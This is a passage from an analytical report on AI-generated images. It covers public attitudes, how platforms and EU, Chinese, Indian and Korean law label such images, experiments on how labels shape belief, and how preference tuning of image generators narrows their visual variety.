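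In May 2023 Pixiv restricted large-scale uploads, banned the use of AI to imitate a particular artist and removed AI work from Fanbox, its subscription service. Wei found that new uploads then fell by about 10%. The number of new human creators had been about 4% lower in early 2023 than a year earlier, but it recovered after the restrictions. The recovery is encouraging, but it is unclear whether the restrictions caused these changes, because some artists left in protest over AI at about the same time and Wei had no comparison group to show what would have happened under the old rules.

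Upload limits address volume directly. On Pixiv, illustrators who joined after the launch and mainly used AI posted about 15 works a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators, so a generous limit would affect few people who draw by hand. Stock photographers upload far more, which makes such limits harder to design. According to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025), the photographer Robert Kneschke counted 313 million AI images on Adobe Stock in April 2025, beside 342 million others. Adobe disputes the percentage. In May, Adobe introduced upload limits based partly on contributors' sales and past acceptance rates. Photographers were already complaining that Adobe rejected their work as too similar to images in its collection, and one said their acceptance rate had dropped from 95% to 20% or less.

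## What people say they want and whether labels reach them

Opinion surveys usually ask about AI-generated images in general, without showing any. The answers are mostly negative but depend on what the images are for.

### What people say

The most detailed questions are about advertising. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* reports that 49% of US adults viewed businesses' use of AI to create advertisements negatively and 19% viewed it positively in a 2026 survey run with Bentley University. Three quarters accepted AI for ideas and early drafts if the business disclosed it, and 53% accepted it for the final text, images or videos. But 62% said businesses should not use AI to create people or voices, even with disclosure. When researchers hid the source, AI-generated images did best with faces, so people object most to the kind of AI image they seem to find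 most attractive.

YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found similar unease about AI generating realistic images of public figures. Of 1,082 US adult citizens asked in April 2026, 59% opposed it and 21% were in favour.

In Gallup's survey, young adults were the most critical of AI in advertising, with 66% of people aged 18 to 29 viewing it negatively, compared with 38% of those aged 45 to 59 and 46% of those aged 60 and over. This offers little evidence that younger people are growing comfortable with AI images. In de Rooij's pooled art experiments, however, the label effect was stronger among older participants. Someone can object to companies using AI without giving a painting a lower rating because it is labelled as AI-made.

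Many people also want labels. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 900 people in the United States and the European Union. When asked whether they would like AI labels on real social media platforms, 75.7% said yes and 13.5% said no. The participants were paid and had just spent about ten minutes looking for false claims in posts, some of which were labeled, so labels may have seemed more useful to them than they do in an ordinary feed. CNET's *Half of US Adults Who Use Social Media Want Better Labels* found less demand among 2,443 US social media users. In the same survey, 94% said they had seen AI-generated or altered content, but only 44% felt confident that they could tell it from real images and videos.

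Some widely quoted figures are not specific to images. *Eight-in-ten Americans see AI on social media at least sometimes* (2026) reports a Verasight survey that asked 1,000 US adults in May, "How often do you see AI on social media?" Some of the 80% who answered at least "sometimes" may have been thinking of written posts or chatbots.

### Why opinions and choices differ

Nearly half of Americans dislike AI-made advertising, yet Exner and colleagues found no significant difference in clicks between AI-generated and human-made images from the same campaign. One reason is that people can only judge AI advertising by the images they recognise as AI-made. In that study, raters took almost half of the AI-generated images for human-made, and the ones that looked AI-made had a lower click-through rate, so people are basing their opinions on the less successful images.

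People may also be mistaking human-made work for AI-made work. In Gallup's survey, 79% said they had seen an advertisement in the past 30 days that looked AI-made, but Exner and colleagues' raters thought a quarter of the human-made images looked AI-made too.

Pew Research Center (2026) found that a quarter or less of US adults use chatbots to create or edit images or videos, so most people probably base their opinions of AI images on ones that other people made. People who make their own can discard the failures, and may come to think better of the technology than people who only see what others post.

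Survey answers also reflect people's views about companies and politics. In Gallup's survey, 59% of Democrats viewed AI in advertising negatively, compared with 36% of Republicans. Differences in visual taste are unlikely to explain a gap that large, and Gallup links it to Republicans' greater trust that businesses will use AI responsibly.

What people are doing online matters too. Emily Thorson, a political scientist quoted by Syracuse University's Maxwell School, says that people who watch short videos purely for entertainment may only care whether a video is entertaining, while people who want to learn something or keep up with a community may mind AI content more. Sprout Social's *Q1 2026 Pulse Survey Analysis* (2026), from a company that sells social media software, fits this view. People most often said they stopped on a post for entertainment or humour (30%), followed by usefulness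 (26%) and visual quality (20%).

People who object to AI images aren't hypocrites for failing to avoid them when they don't know which ones they are. When Lee's team labelled AI advertisements, people clicked on them much less, as you would expect from the surveys.

### How a label reaches a viewer

A platform can learn that an image is AI-generated in four ways, and each can fail.

The simplest way to find out whether an image is AI-generated is to ask the person who posts it. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn require users to disclose realistic synthetic content that could mislead people. This depends on users being honest and understanding the disclosure option. One person in the researchers' focus groups had tried Instagram's setting and couldn't see that it made any difference.

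The second is metadata, information stored in the image file. Many companies use a standard called C2PA, which attaches a cryptographically signed record of the tool used and any later edits. The signature makes the record hard to forge, but anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and some platforms remove it when users upload a file.

A watermark is harder to lose because the generator hides it in the pixels. A watermark helps only if the generator adds one and the platform has software that can read it. Many people make images with tools that don't add one.

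The last method is detection software, which looks for traces that generators leave in images. It can work on unmarked images, but it has trouble with new generators and with images altered to fool it. It can also mistake human-made images for AI-generated ones. In August 2026 the online publication Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

People object when a platform wrongly labels their work, whatever labeling method it uses. Meta hurriedly changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had mislabeled their images.

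### How many AI images get a label

Indicator has twice tested how often platforms label AI content. In October 2025 it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, about a third. In March 2026 it repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The table combines Indicator's results with an explanation from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

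| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | Whose content it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All of OpenAI's and Google's, none of Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, none of Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | None of Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's |

LinkedIn missed Meta's content, and Pinterest missed Google's. Google and OpenAI put their disclosure inside a C2PA record, while Meta uses a simpler metadata field that IPTC maintains. LinkedIn reads only C2PA records, and Instagram reads only the IPTC field. Pinterest reads both, but it couldn't interpret the more complex version of C2PA that Google uses. IPTC recommends that every generator add both, which would be an easy way to fix many of these failures.

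Every platform except Instagram did better in March than in October. But the audit probably overstates how much AI content gets a label in ordinary use, because all three companies' tools are well known and at least some of their output carries a mark. People who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark. In a separate audit, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, AI Forensics examined search results. Only 13 of the top Instagram results contained AI-generated images, and only three of those (23%) had a label. On TikTok, users' own disclosures were often buried in a long list of hashtags.

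Patchy labelling makes a missing label almost useless as evidence that a person made the image. Suppose that 20% of the images in a feed are AI-generated and that the platform never labels a human-made image by mistake. If it labels 67% of the AI-generated images, about 8% of the unlabelled images are AI-generated. At Instagram's labelling rate of 14%, the figure is about 18%, close to the 20% there would be with no labels.

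AI-generated images may now be labelled more consistently in advertisements than in ordinary posts. According to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*, Meta has scanned every advertisement on Facebook and Instagram since 1 June 2026 and labelled those with AI-generated images or video, and advertisers can't opt out. Independent testers would need to check how many AI-generated advertisements Meta misses.

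### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats hidden marks and visible labels separately. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide image generators have had to mark their output in a form that software can read. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Images made before 2 August don't need a mark, according to the law firm Reed Smith. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has moved some of the Act's other deadlines. The deadline for many high-risk AI systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

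The duty to show a visible label is much narrower. It applies to people and organisations that use AI professionally, and for images it covers only deepfakes. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a deepfake can be any image that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A restaurant's realistic AI-generated picture of a burger could therefore count, but a picture of an obviously invented dragon would not. Artists must disclose deepfakes in their work, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil it. Minor edits such as cropping or removing red eye need no mark.

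These rules are accompanied by the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, which sets more specific measures for companies that sign it. For images that circulate online, Orrick lists both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, so a screenshot would remove the metadata but not the watermark. Signatories must also offer a detector, generally for free, and make their detection systems work together by 2 February 2027.

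This should help platforms recognise AI-generated images, but it doesn't guarantee that viewers will see a label. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* assign the duties to the companies that provide generators and the professionals who use them. A hidden mark on somebody's holiday picture becomes a visible label only if the platform chooses to show one, or if another law requires it to.

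China gives platforms a much larger role. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, requires platforms to check each file's metadata and add a prominent notice if it identifies the content as synthetic. If the metadata does not, but the user declares the image to be AI-generated, the notice says that it may be. Without a declaration, a platform that finds other traces of AI must label the content as suspected AI. The rules also forbid removing or forging labels. One large gap is that a generator may supply an image without a visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling the image.

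India has required labels since 20 February 2026 on synthetic images that look real. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* explains that platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask people whether their content is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answers. South Korea's labelling law took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,400 (PetaPixel, *South Korea's Landmark Laws Require Labels on AI-Generated Content*, 2026), is too small to worry a large platform.

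### What partial labelling does to belief

Even an accurate label shows only how an image was made, and an AI-generated image can illustrate a true story. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether viewers distinguish an image's origin from the truth of the claim it accompanies. In April 2025 they showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU the same 24 social media posts, each with an image and a claim. Half the images were AI-generated and half were human-made, and half of each kind came with a true claim.

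The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. One saw no labels, and another saw labels on all the AI-generated images and no others. In the last group, a third of the images were mislabelled, with some AI-generated images left unlabelled and some human-made ones labelled as AI-generated. Participants said whether they believed each claim.

The table shows how the odds of believing a claim changed compared with the group that saw no labels. The figures come from the coefficients of the study's statistical model and are rounded to the nearest five percentage points.

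| Post | All labels correct | A third of images mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | −30% | −5% |
| True claim, AI-generated image | −30% | −10% |
| False claim, human-made image | +20% | +15% |
| True claim, human-made image | +10% | 0% |

When all the labels were correct, they reduced belief in true and false claims with AI-generated images by about the same amount. People seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false. They also became more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, which had no label. The small increase for true claims with human-made images was not statistically significant.

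Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.046), so it is weak evidence that labels do net harm. Labels did help with the problem lawmakers have in mind, since people rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI-generated images when there were labels and 82.1% when there were none.

Mislabelling a third of the images removed most of that benefit. In this group, four of the six false posts with AI-generated images had labels, yet people believed the six posts almost as often as they would have with no labels at all, probably because they became more trusting of the two unlabelled ones. In Indicator's March audit, even the best platforms left about a third of AI content unlabelled, so their labels were roughly as unreliable as the ones in this group.

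One explanation is that people assume a platform has checked everything it leaves unlabelled. Psychologists have found the same effect with warnings about misinformation, and call it the implied truth effect. Another explanation is that worrying about AI distracts people from older tricks, such as using a genuine photograph of a different event. The experiment's results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

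People still suspect that some unlabelled images are AI-generated. In the group where every label was correct, 67.3% said they had noticed unlabelled AI-generated images. The question may have prompted that answer, but it suggests that people can doubt a labelling system and still rely on it.

The setting probably strengthened these effects, because the researchers told participants to identify false claims. Someone scrolling past the same posts might not notice the label, or might not care whether the claim was true. The posts also covered news and similar topics, so the results may not apply to art or advertising.

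A larger experiment in Britain found that an AI label modestly reduced trust outside such a task. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a representative sample of 3,861 adults a news article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC web page with an image. For half, a note at the end said that ChatGPT had generated the report. The note lowered accuracy ratings by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and made people less interested in the policy. It didn't significantly change their support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation. The label covered the text as well as the image, so labelling only the image could have a smaller effect.

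Reading a short explanation of generative AI beforehand reduced the loss of trust. Platforms could similarly explain that a label tells people how an image was made, not whether the post is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend this, but they didn't test whether it would prevent the side effects they found.

### Filters that hide AI images

Few large platforms offer a filter that lets people who dislike AI images avoid them without judging each one. AI Directory, summarising a report by The Verge, says Pinterest and DeviantArt have settings that reduce AI content, but they are hard to find and the reporter still saw many posts that looked AI-made. Google had nothing to share about plans for a filter, and TikTok didn't reply.

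A filter can hide only the content that the platform recognises as AI-generated. If Pinterest's filter uses the same signals as its labels, someone who turned it on during Indicator's March audit would still have seen about a third of the AI content, including everything from Google. The filter would also hide any human-made image mislabelled as AI, which would harm the artist far more than an unwanted label.

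Platforms can also separate AI content by putting it in its own feed. PYMNTS's *Social Media Overhaul Platforms to Separate AI Content* describes Vibes, a Meta feed that contains only AI-generated video clips. Vibes serves people who want AI content, but it doesn't remove such content from the feeds of people who don't.

The share of users who turn on a filter for AI images would be a better measure of aversion than most survey questions, because those users give up pictures they might have liked. Platforms have published little about this, and a low share would be hard to interpret while the settings are difficult to find. A platform could get a clearer answer by offering the filter to a random group of users on their home screen, then checking a month later how many had kept it on.

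## How training on human ratings and viewers' choices can make pictures more alike

Developers use people's choices to train image generators, so those choices affect which images exist as well as which ones succeed. In preference tuning, people compare generated images, and developers adjust the generator to produce more of the kind that people picked. This can make the output very uniform even when people's shared taste is modest.

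### From votes to a tuned generator

Raters usually see two images that AI made from the same prompt, and pick the better one. Developers use many such votes to train a reward model, software that gives each image a score, r. The standard formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers image A to image B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula predicts that raters will split evenly between two images with equal scores. If one image scores a point higher, it predicts that 73% of raters will pick that image, and a two-point lead raises this to 88%. Training finds the scores that best fit the votes.

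*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) describes how early collections of votes differed in what they asked for. Pick-a-Pic told people to "Click the image you personally prefer." Raters for ImageReward ranked four images by fidelity, harmlessness and how well they matched the prompt. Diffusion-DPO, a method from the same period, trains the generator directly on the votes, without a separate reward model.

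Collections of human ratings are now much larger. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a reward model trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare AI models. The votes date from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover images from more than 100 generators. The reward model doesn't explicitly check whether an image follows the prompt, so the researchers added separate scores for that. They also added a penalty for known tricks that earn high scores.

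During tuning, the generator makes images, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A generator that pursued the score alone could end up making strange images that the reward model wrongly rates highly. Developers therefore often add a penalty of strength b, which grows as the generator's output moves away from what it produced at the start. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, give the result that best balances the score against the penalty:

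new probability of an image = starting probability × exp(r / b) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small b means a weak penalty, so differences in score have a larger effect.

### How a mild preference takes over

Suppose 60% of raters prefer style A to style B, and the generator starts by producing each style half the time. The voting formula scores A higher than B by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points. Tuning then multiplies the ratio of A pictures to B pictures by exp(0.41 / b).

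| Penalty strength b | Images in style A for each one in style B | Share in style A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |

When b is 1, the output matches the votes. When b is 0.1, B almost never appears, even though 40% of people prefer it. As b approaches zero, only the highest-scoring image remains.

A developer can sometimes please the most users by giving everyone the same style. If 60% of users are happy only with style A and 40% only with style B, and each user gets one image, giving everyone A pleases 60% of them. A random mix of 60% A and 40% B pleases only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because many people get the wrong style. Giving each user one image of each style would please everybody, but a reward model that scores images one at a time can't reward a pair for being different. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) identifies this kind of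 scoring as a cause of lost variety.

Tuning can also favour a compromise that few people love, the image company Krea argues in a passage quoted in *The rise of opinionated models* (2025). If one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, merging their votes gives a generator that satisfies neither. According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's work, the typical result is a simple symmetrical composition with softened textures.

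The voting formula shows how that could happen. Suppose 40% of people like photographs best, 40% like drawings best, and 20% like a bland middle style best. Suppose also that everyone in the two larger groups prefers the middle style to the other group's favourite. The middle style then wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two. If the generator starts with a third of each and b is 0.1, the middle style ends up with 97% of the output, although only 20% of people like it best.

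In practice, developers can stop training before it reaches these figures. Training can also be harder to reverse than the formula suggests. Liu and colleagues point out that the penalty acts only on images the generator still produces. Once the generator stops making a certain kind of picture, training no longer pushes it to bring that kind back.

### How much variety tuned generators lose

Liu and colleagues measured the loss of diversity in two open generators. The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which they tuned with PickScore, a reward model trained on the Pick-a-Pic votes. One diversity measure uses DreamSim, software that scores how similar two images look. The other, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains.

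| Version | Reward (0 to 1) | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.17 | 0.65 | 73 |
| Tuned without a penalty | 0.74 | 0.38 | 36 |
| Tuned with a penalty | 0.74 | 0.40 | 39 |
| Tuned with DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.47 | 44 |

Tuning halved the effective number of distinct images, and the penalty recovered very little of the loss. DRIFT, Liu and colleagues' own method, recovered more. It leaves out images that differ most from the rest of their group, adds random noise to the prompts during training, and gives each image a bonus for looking unlike the others made from the same prompt. It recovered about a third of the lost diversity as measured by DreamSim, but only a fifth as measured by the Vendi score. The Vendi score is the fairer measure because DRIFT uses DreamSim in training.

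Tuning can also make pictures more alike even when users ask for variety. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,200 prompts requesting particular kinds of faces, artistic styles, layouts, and lighting or colour. They tested the prompts on the generator FLUX.1 Dev before and after tuning it with the reward model HPS-v2.1. The score for coverage of artistic styles fell from 0.179 to 0.044 with one common tuning method, Flow-GRPO, and to 0.130 with another, DanceGRPO. Both tuned versions made near-identical faces for prompts describing different people, and didn't produce the black-and-white images that some prompts requested.

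After Flow-GRPO tuning, the HPS-v2.1 score rose from 0.310 to 0.367, while a measure of how well the images matched their prompts fell from 0.315 to 0.283. A developer who tracked only the HPS-v2.1 score would think the generator had improved.

Chen, Hu and colleagues avoided the loss of style coverage by correcting the reward model. They had noticed that the model gave glossy images high scores even when the prompt asked for minimalism, and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered those scores. Their method learns a similar correction automatically and applies it throughout tuning. Style coverage rose to 0.253, higher than before tuning, so preference tuning doesn't have to make images more alike.

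These experiments used generators from 2022 and 2024, which academic researchers tuned with one or two public reward models. Companies may tune their products differently. *ACVA-Bench* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems by asking six generators for three images of each of 150 abstract Chinese words, such as those for loyalty and freedom. Software checked whether each image conveyed the word's meaning and compared the three images' appearance and underlying ideas.

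OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 was the most accurate generator, conveying the word's meaning in 90% of its images, but it was also the most repetitive. For 112 of the 150 words, its images were less varied than the median in both appearance and idea. It repeatedly drew marriage as rings and hearts, and freedom as a bird in flight. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image conveyed the meaning in 80% of its images and was below the median on both measures for only 49 words. A generator can therefore be fairly accurate without being as repetitive as GPT-Image-2.

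A weak generator's images can look varied because they get the meaning wrong in different ways. Qwen-Image had only 26 low-variety words, but just 13% of its images conveyed the right meaning. The study also doesn't establish that preference tuning caused GPT-Image-2's repetition. A generator may draw a bird for freedom because many pictures of freedom in its training data show one.

AI Engineer (2026) describes a slide from a Krea researcher's talk that shows a similar contrast. For the prompt "burning skull", Krea's model made four varied images, while a model labelled "ChatGPT 2" made four orange skulls with similar compositions. Krea chose both the prompt and the examples, so the slide illustrates the problem but adds little evidence.

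### What reward models favour

How generic the output becomes depends on which images the reward model scores highly. For faces, those seem to be the attractive ones. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. Of the two real faces, people tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher, even though neither was a better-made image.

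The preference was weaker among people asked to judge "image fidelity/quality" than among those asked to judge "aesthetic preference", but it didn't disappear. Participants rated the faces' attractiveness after ranking them, which may have strengthened the link somewhat.

The researchers then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. Attractive AI-generated faces scored 124 points higher than less attractive real ones, which on the usual leaderboard scale means winning about two comparisons in three. A company could therefore raise its ranking on such a leaderboard by making the people in its images more attractive.

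Testing the reward models directly avoids the problem of people influencing their own ratings. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 photographs to strengthen or weaken one of 40 facial features at a time, such as a pointed nose or bushy eyebrows. For four of the five reward models, the score rose most consistently with the edit for attractiveness (r = 0.49 to 0.68). The exception was ImageReward (r = 0.30), whose instructions to raters put the least weight on personal taste.

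In Mannering and colleagues' experiments, tuning with such scores made generated faces more attractive, younger and more often female. When the researchers asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then optimised the image for a high score, its estimated attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be one reason why Alvero and colleagues found that generated faces were more attractive than photographed ones, though training data full of models and celebrities could have the same effect.

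*Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of AI tools that fill in missing parts of images, found that the reward model HPSv2 favours bright lighting, rich detail and vivid colours. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that optimising images for HPS or ImageReward made the people in them less varied and more often White.

Strong colour was also one of the features that made advertising images look AI-made, so tuning a generator to please raters could make its images easier to recognise as AI-made. The essay *Epistemic calibration* compares such tuning to a wall of televisions in a shop, each set to its brightest, most vibrant picture. A rater who compares two images for a few seconds may pick the more vivid one without wanting every picture to look like that.

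Reward models can also penalise images for having qualities that users request. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts for images with qualities such as poor lighting, clashing colours or negative emotions. For each prompt, a reward model had to choose between an image with these qualities and a more conventional one. HPSv3, a newer reward model, picked the image that better matched the prompt only 38% of the time. CLIP, an image-text matching model with no preference training, did so 91% of the time, so the task was not too hard for software.

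In a narrower test, Guo and colleagues edited happy faces to look angry, sad or afraid. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 gave the angry face the higher score in only 19% of cases. It also gave about 10,000 real paintings an average of 5.9 points, lower than the averages for most modern generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.2, while polished AI-generated images can reach 10 to 15. A generator trained on this score would learn to avoid making anything like these paintings, though the scores don't show that people dislike them.

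One reason may be how HPSv3's developers chose their data. Guo and colleagues report that the developers accepted only raters who agreed with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence that raters agreed. This filtering makes the votes more reliable but removes pairs on which tastes differ, so a preference that 40% of people share would hardly appear in the data.

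The bias is fairly easy to reduce. Mannering and colleagues estimated each face's attractiveness with software and adjusted the reward model's score to account for it. This cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 images. But developers would have to find and correct each bias separately, and a generic style may be harder to measure than an attractive face.

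### Generic images without raters

Generators can drift towards generic pictures even when nobody is rating or choosing them. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, linked the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The generator made an image from a prompt, LLaVA described the image in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. Each run repeated this 100 times with no human involvement.

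Hintze and colleagues chose 100 starting prompts that were as different as possible and ran each one at seven levels of randomness in the descriptions, for a total of 700 runs. One run began with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal, moved on to people reading in a library, then to the library's architecture, and ended with a luxurious red room. The last descriptions from all 700 runs fell into 12 groups, a result the researchers call "visual elevator music". The groups included stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night.

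The number 12 is less reliable than the general pattern. When the researchers analysed each level of randomness separately, they found between 14 and 20 groups. The full collection can't really contain fewer kinds of picture than one of its parts, so the count must depend partly on the statistical method. It would also help to know how many groups the same method finds among the starting prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) raises a similar objection to research on text, which is that answers to one prompt will always look alike next to answers to unrelated prompts, even when they express different ideas.

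The instructions may also have influenced the runs. A 50-word limit forces LLaVA to leave out unusual details, and the researchers asked for "vivid, artistic terms", which suit dramatic scenes such as a stormy lighthouse better than ordinary ones such as a committee meeting. But the drift recurred with all 16 combinations of four generators and four describing models. The choice of describing model accounted for about 14% of the variation in how much the text changed at each step, and the choice of generator for only 0.2%, which suggests that much of the drift comes from describing pictures in words.

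Hintze suspects the models' training data is largely responsible. "The common denominator in those images is what we take pictures of," he told Scimex in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*. In some longer runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the images stayed the same for hundreds and then suddenly switched to another generic subject.

The experiment can't show what happens when AI trains on its own output, because the models weren't trained during the runs, although Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) presents it as a first answer to that question. It also has little to do with viewers' preferences, since nobody chose any of the images. Its main relevance is that a generator needs outside direction to avoid making typical pictures, which a person can provide by repeatedly changing the prompt.

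### Artists and users who adopt AI

People do provide direction, but not always much. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) examined more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an online art platform to see what changed when artists began using image generators. According to Boston University's *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art*, artists who adopted AI doubled their output in the first month, and the increase later settled at about 25%. Ratings of their work rose by up to 50% over time.

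Zhou and Lee also measured how novel each work's subject matter was. Over time, the most novel works became more novel, but the average work became less novel. They describe this as "an expanding but inefficient idea space".

A follow-up by Zhou, Lee and Gu, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, compared artists who used AI with similar artists who did not. At first, a small group of AI users added more novel works in total because they produced much more, although a smaller share of their work was novel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an artist goes from 20 pictures a month, four of them novel, to 40 pictures, six of them novel. The artist now makes two more novel pictures a month, but for somebody scrolling through that work, the share of novel pictures has fallen from 20% to 15%.

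Both the hopeful and the gloomy accounts of AI art can therefore be right about the same platform, because people who search hard for something new will find more of it even as those who look at whatever comes up see more repetition. The higher ratings also suggest that this audience either did not mind the drop in average novelty or minded it less than it liked other things about the new work.

Users' prompts also affect how varied the images are. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) finds that prompts with more similar wording are associated with less varied images. A generator's defaults influence the image most when the prompt specifies little. If a thousand people ask GPT-Image-2 for a picture of freedom, many of them will get a flying bird. Each person may be satisfied, since they see only their own image.

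Users who know what they want can avoid the polished default style of the best commercial systems by writing more specific prompts. When Guo and colleagues asked Google's Nano Banana for deliberately unattractive images, the HPSv3 score of its images fell by 9.4 points compared with ordinary prompts. The score for a heavily tuned version of FLUX fell by only 1.1 points, because it mostly kept making attractive images.

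### Whether viewers' choices spread generic images

Guo and colleagues warn of a loop they call "reversed alignment". People who keep getting polished images may come to see polish as the standard, and their later votes then train the next generator. The Arena votes could contribute to such a loop because people choose among images that existing generators made, so a style that none of those generators produces can't get any votes.

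The effects of weak tuning could add up over several rounds. In the example with styles A and B, tuning at b = 1 gives A 60% of the output. If developers tune the resulting generator again, and raters still prefer A by 60 to 40, A's share reaches 88% after five rounds and 98% after ten. Ten rounds at b = 1 have the same effect as one round at b = 0.1. This wouldn't happen if developers started each round from an untuned model whose training data contained no more of style A than before.

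Viewers' preferences can spread generic images in this way only if people keep choosing typical pictures, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which raters favoured more conventional text even when the alternatives were equally correct, and Mannering and colleagues' raters favoured attractive faces. But on Pixiv the most popular works were still human-made, and in the AI Art Turing Test almost half of the votes for AI-generated favourites went to pictures by one skilled user. People seem to accept typical pictures readily but like unusually good ones most. A reward model trained on quick choices between two images would capture much more of this ready acceptance than of the stronger liking for unusually good pictures.

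People must also be unable or unwilling to avoid AI images. Most people now have little choice, because platforms leave many AI images unlabelled and their filters miss some. But viewers who are tired of glossy portraits can scroll past them without knowing whether AI made them, as long as the platform offers something else. The range of images in people's feeds therefore matters more here than poor labelling.

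The argument also depends on people not getting bored. Psychology experiments have often found that people like a picture more after seeing it a few times, but less after seeing it many times. These experiments repeat the same picture, whereas an AI feed shows new pictures in a similar style, so boredom might take much longer to set in. On Pixiv, AI works were still getting their full share of bookmarks six months after NovelAI's launch, but six months is short compared with the life of most artistic styles.

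Some people do seem to tire of the standard look. *The rise of opinionated models* describes users who fight the "AI look" with long prompts and extra training, although only a small group of enthusiasts and professionals make the effort. Companies have also started to sell an alternative, which suggests that some customers want more variety. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* advertises a generator designed to make more diverse images without oversaturated textures, and *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes a later series of models built for "wide aesthetic diversity".

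Boredom would not necessarily bring variety back, because strong tuning on bored viewers' votes would repeatedly replace one dominant style with another. Suppose that style A has reached 88% of the output and people are so tired of it that only 40% now prefer it to B. Another round of tuning at b = 1 would lower A's share to 84%. Stronger tuning, at b = 0.1, would lower it to 12% and leave B with 88%.

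Raters also have little chance to express boredom, because each vote compares only two images. A developer could test whether this matters by giving some users a heavily tuned generator and others a more varied one for several months. If the first group liked its images more than the second group did in the first week, but used the generator less by the end, quick votes would be a poor guide to what people want over time.

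The strongest reason to doubt that everything will look the same is that variety is now very easy to produce. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reports that prompting alone reliably makes text models' answers more varied. Image generators can also be made more varied without retraining. CADS, which changes only how a generator makes each image, raised the DreamSim diversity of the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 0.65 to 0.69, with a small loss of reward. A company could also offer each user four deliberately different images, which would please people who like one style without taking anything from those who like another.

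Human artists also add variety, as some stock photographers and Pixiv illustrators did when they moved away from subjects that AI users had crowded. But viewers see that variety only if a site's search results and recommendations include it. If a site ranks images by clicks, and most people click on typical pictures, the average visitor could see less and less unusual work even as the range of it on the site grows.
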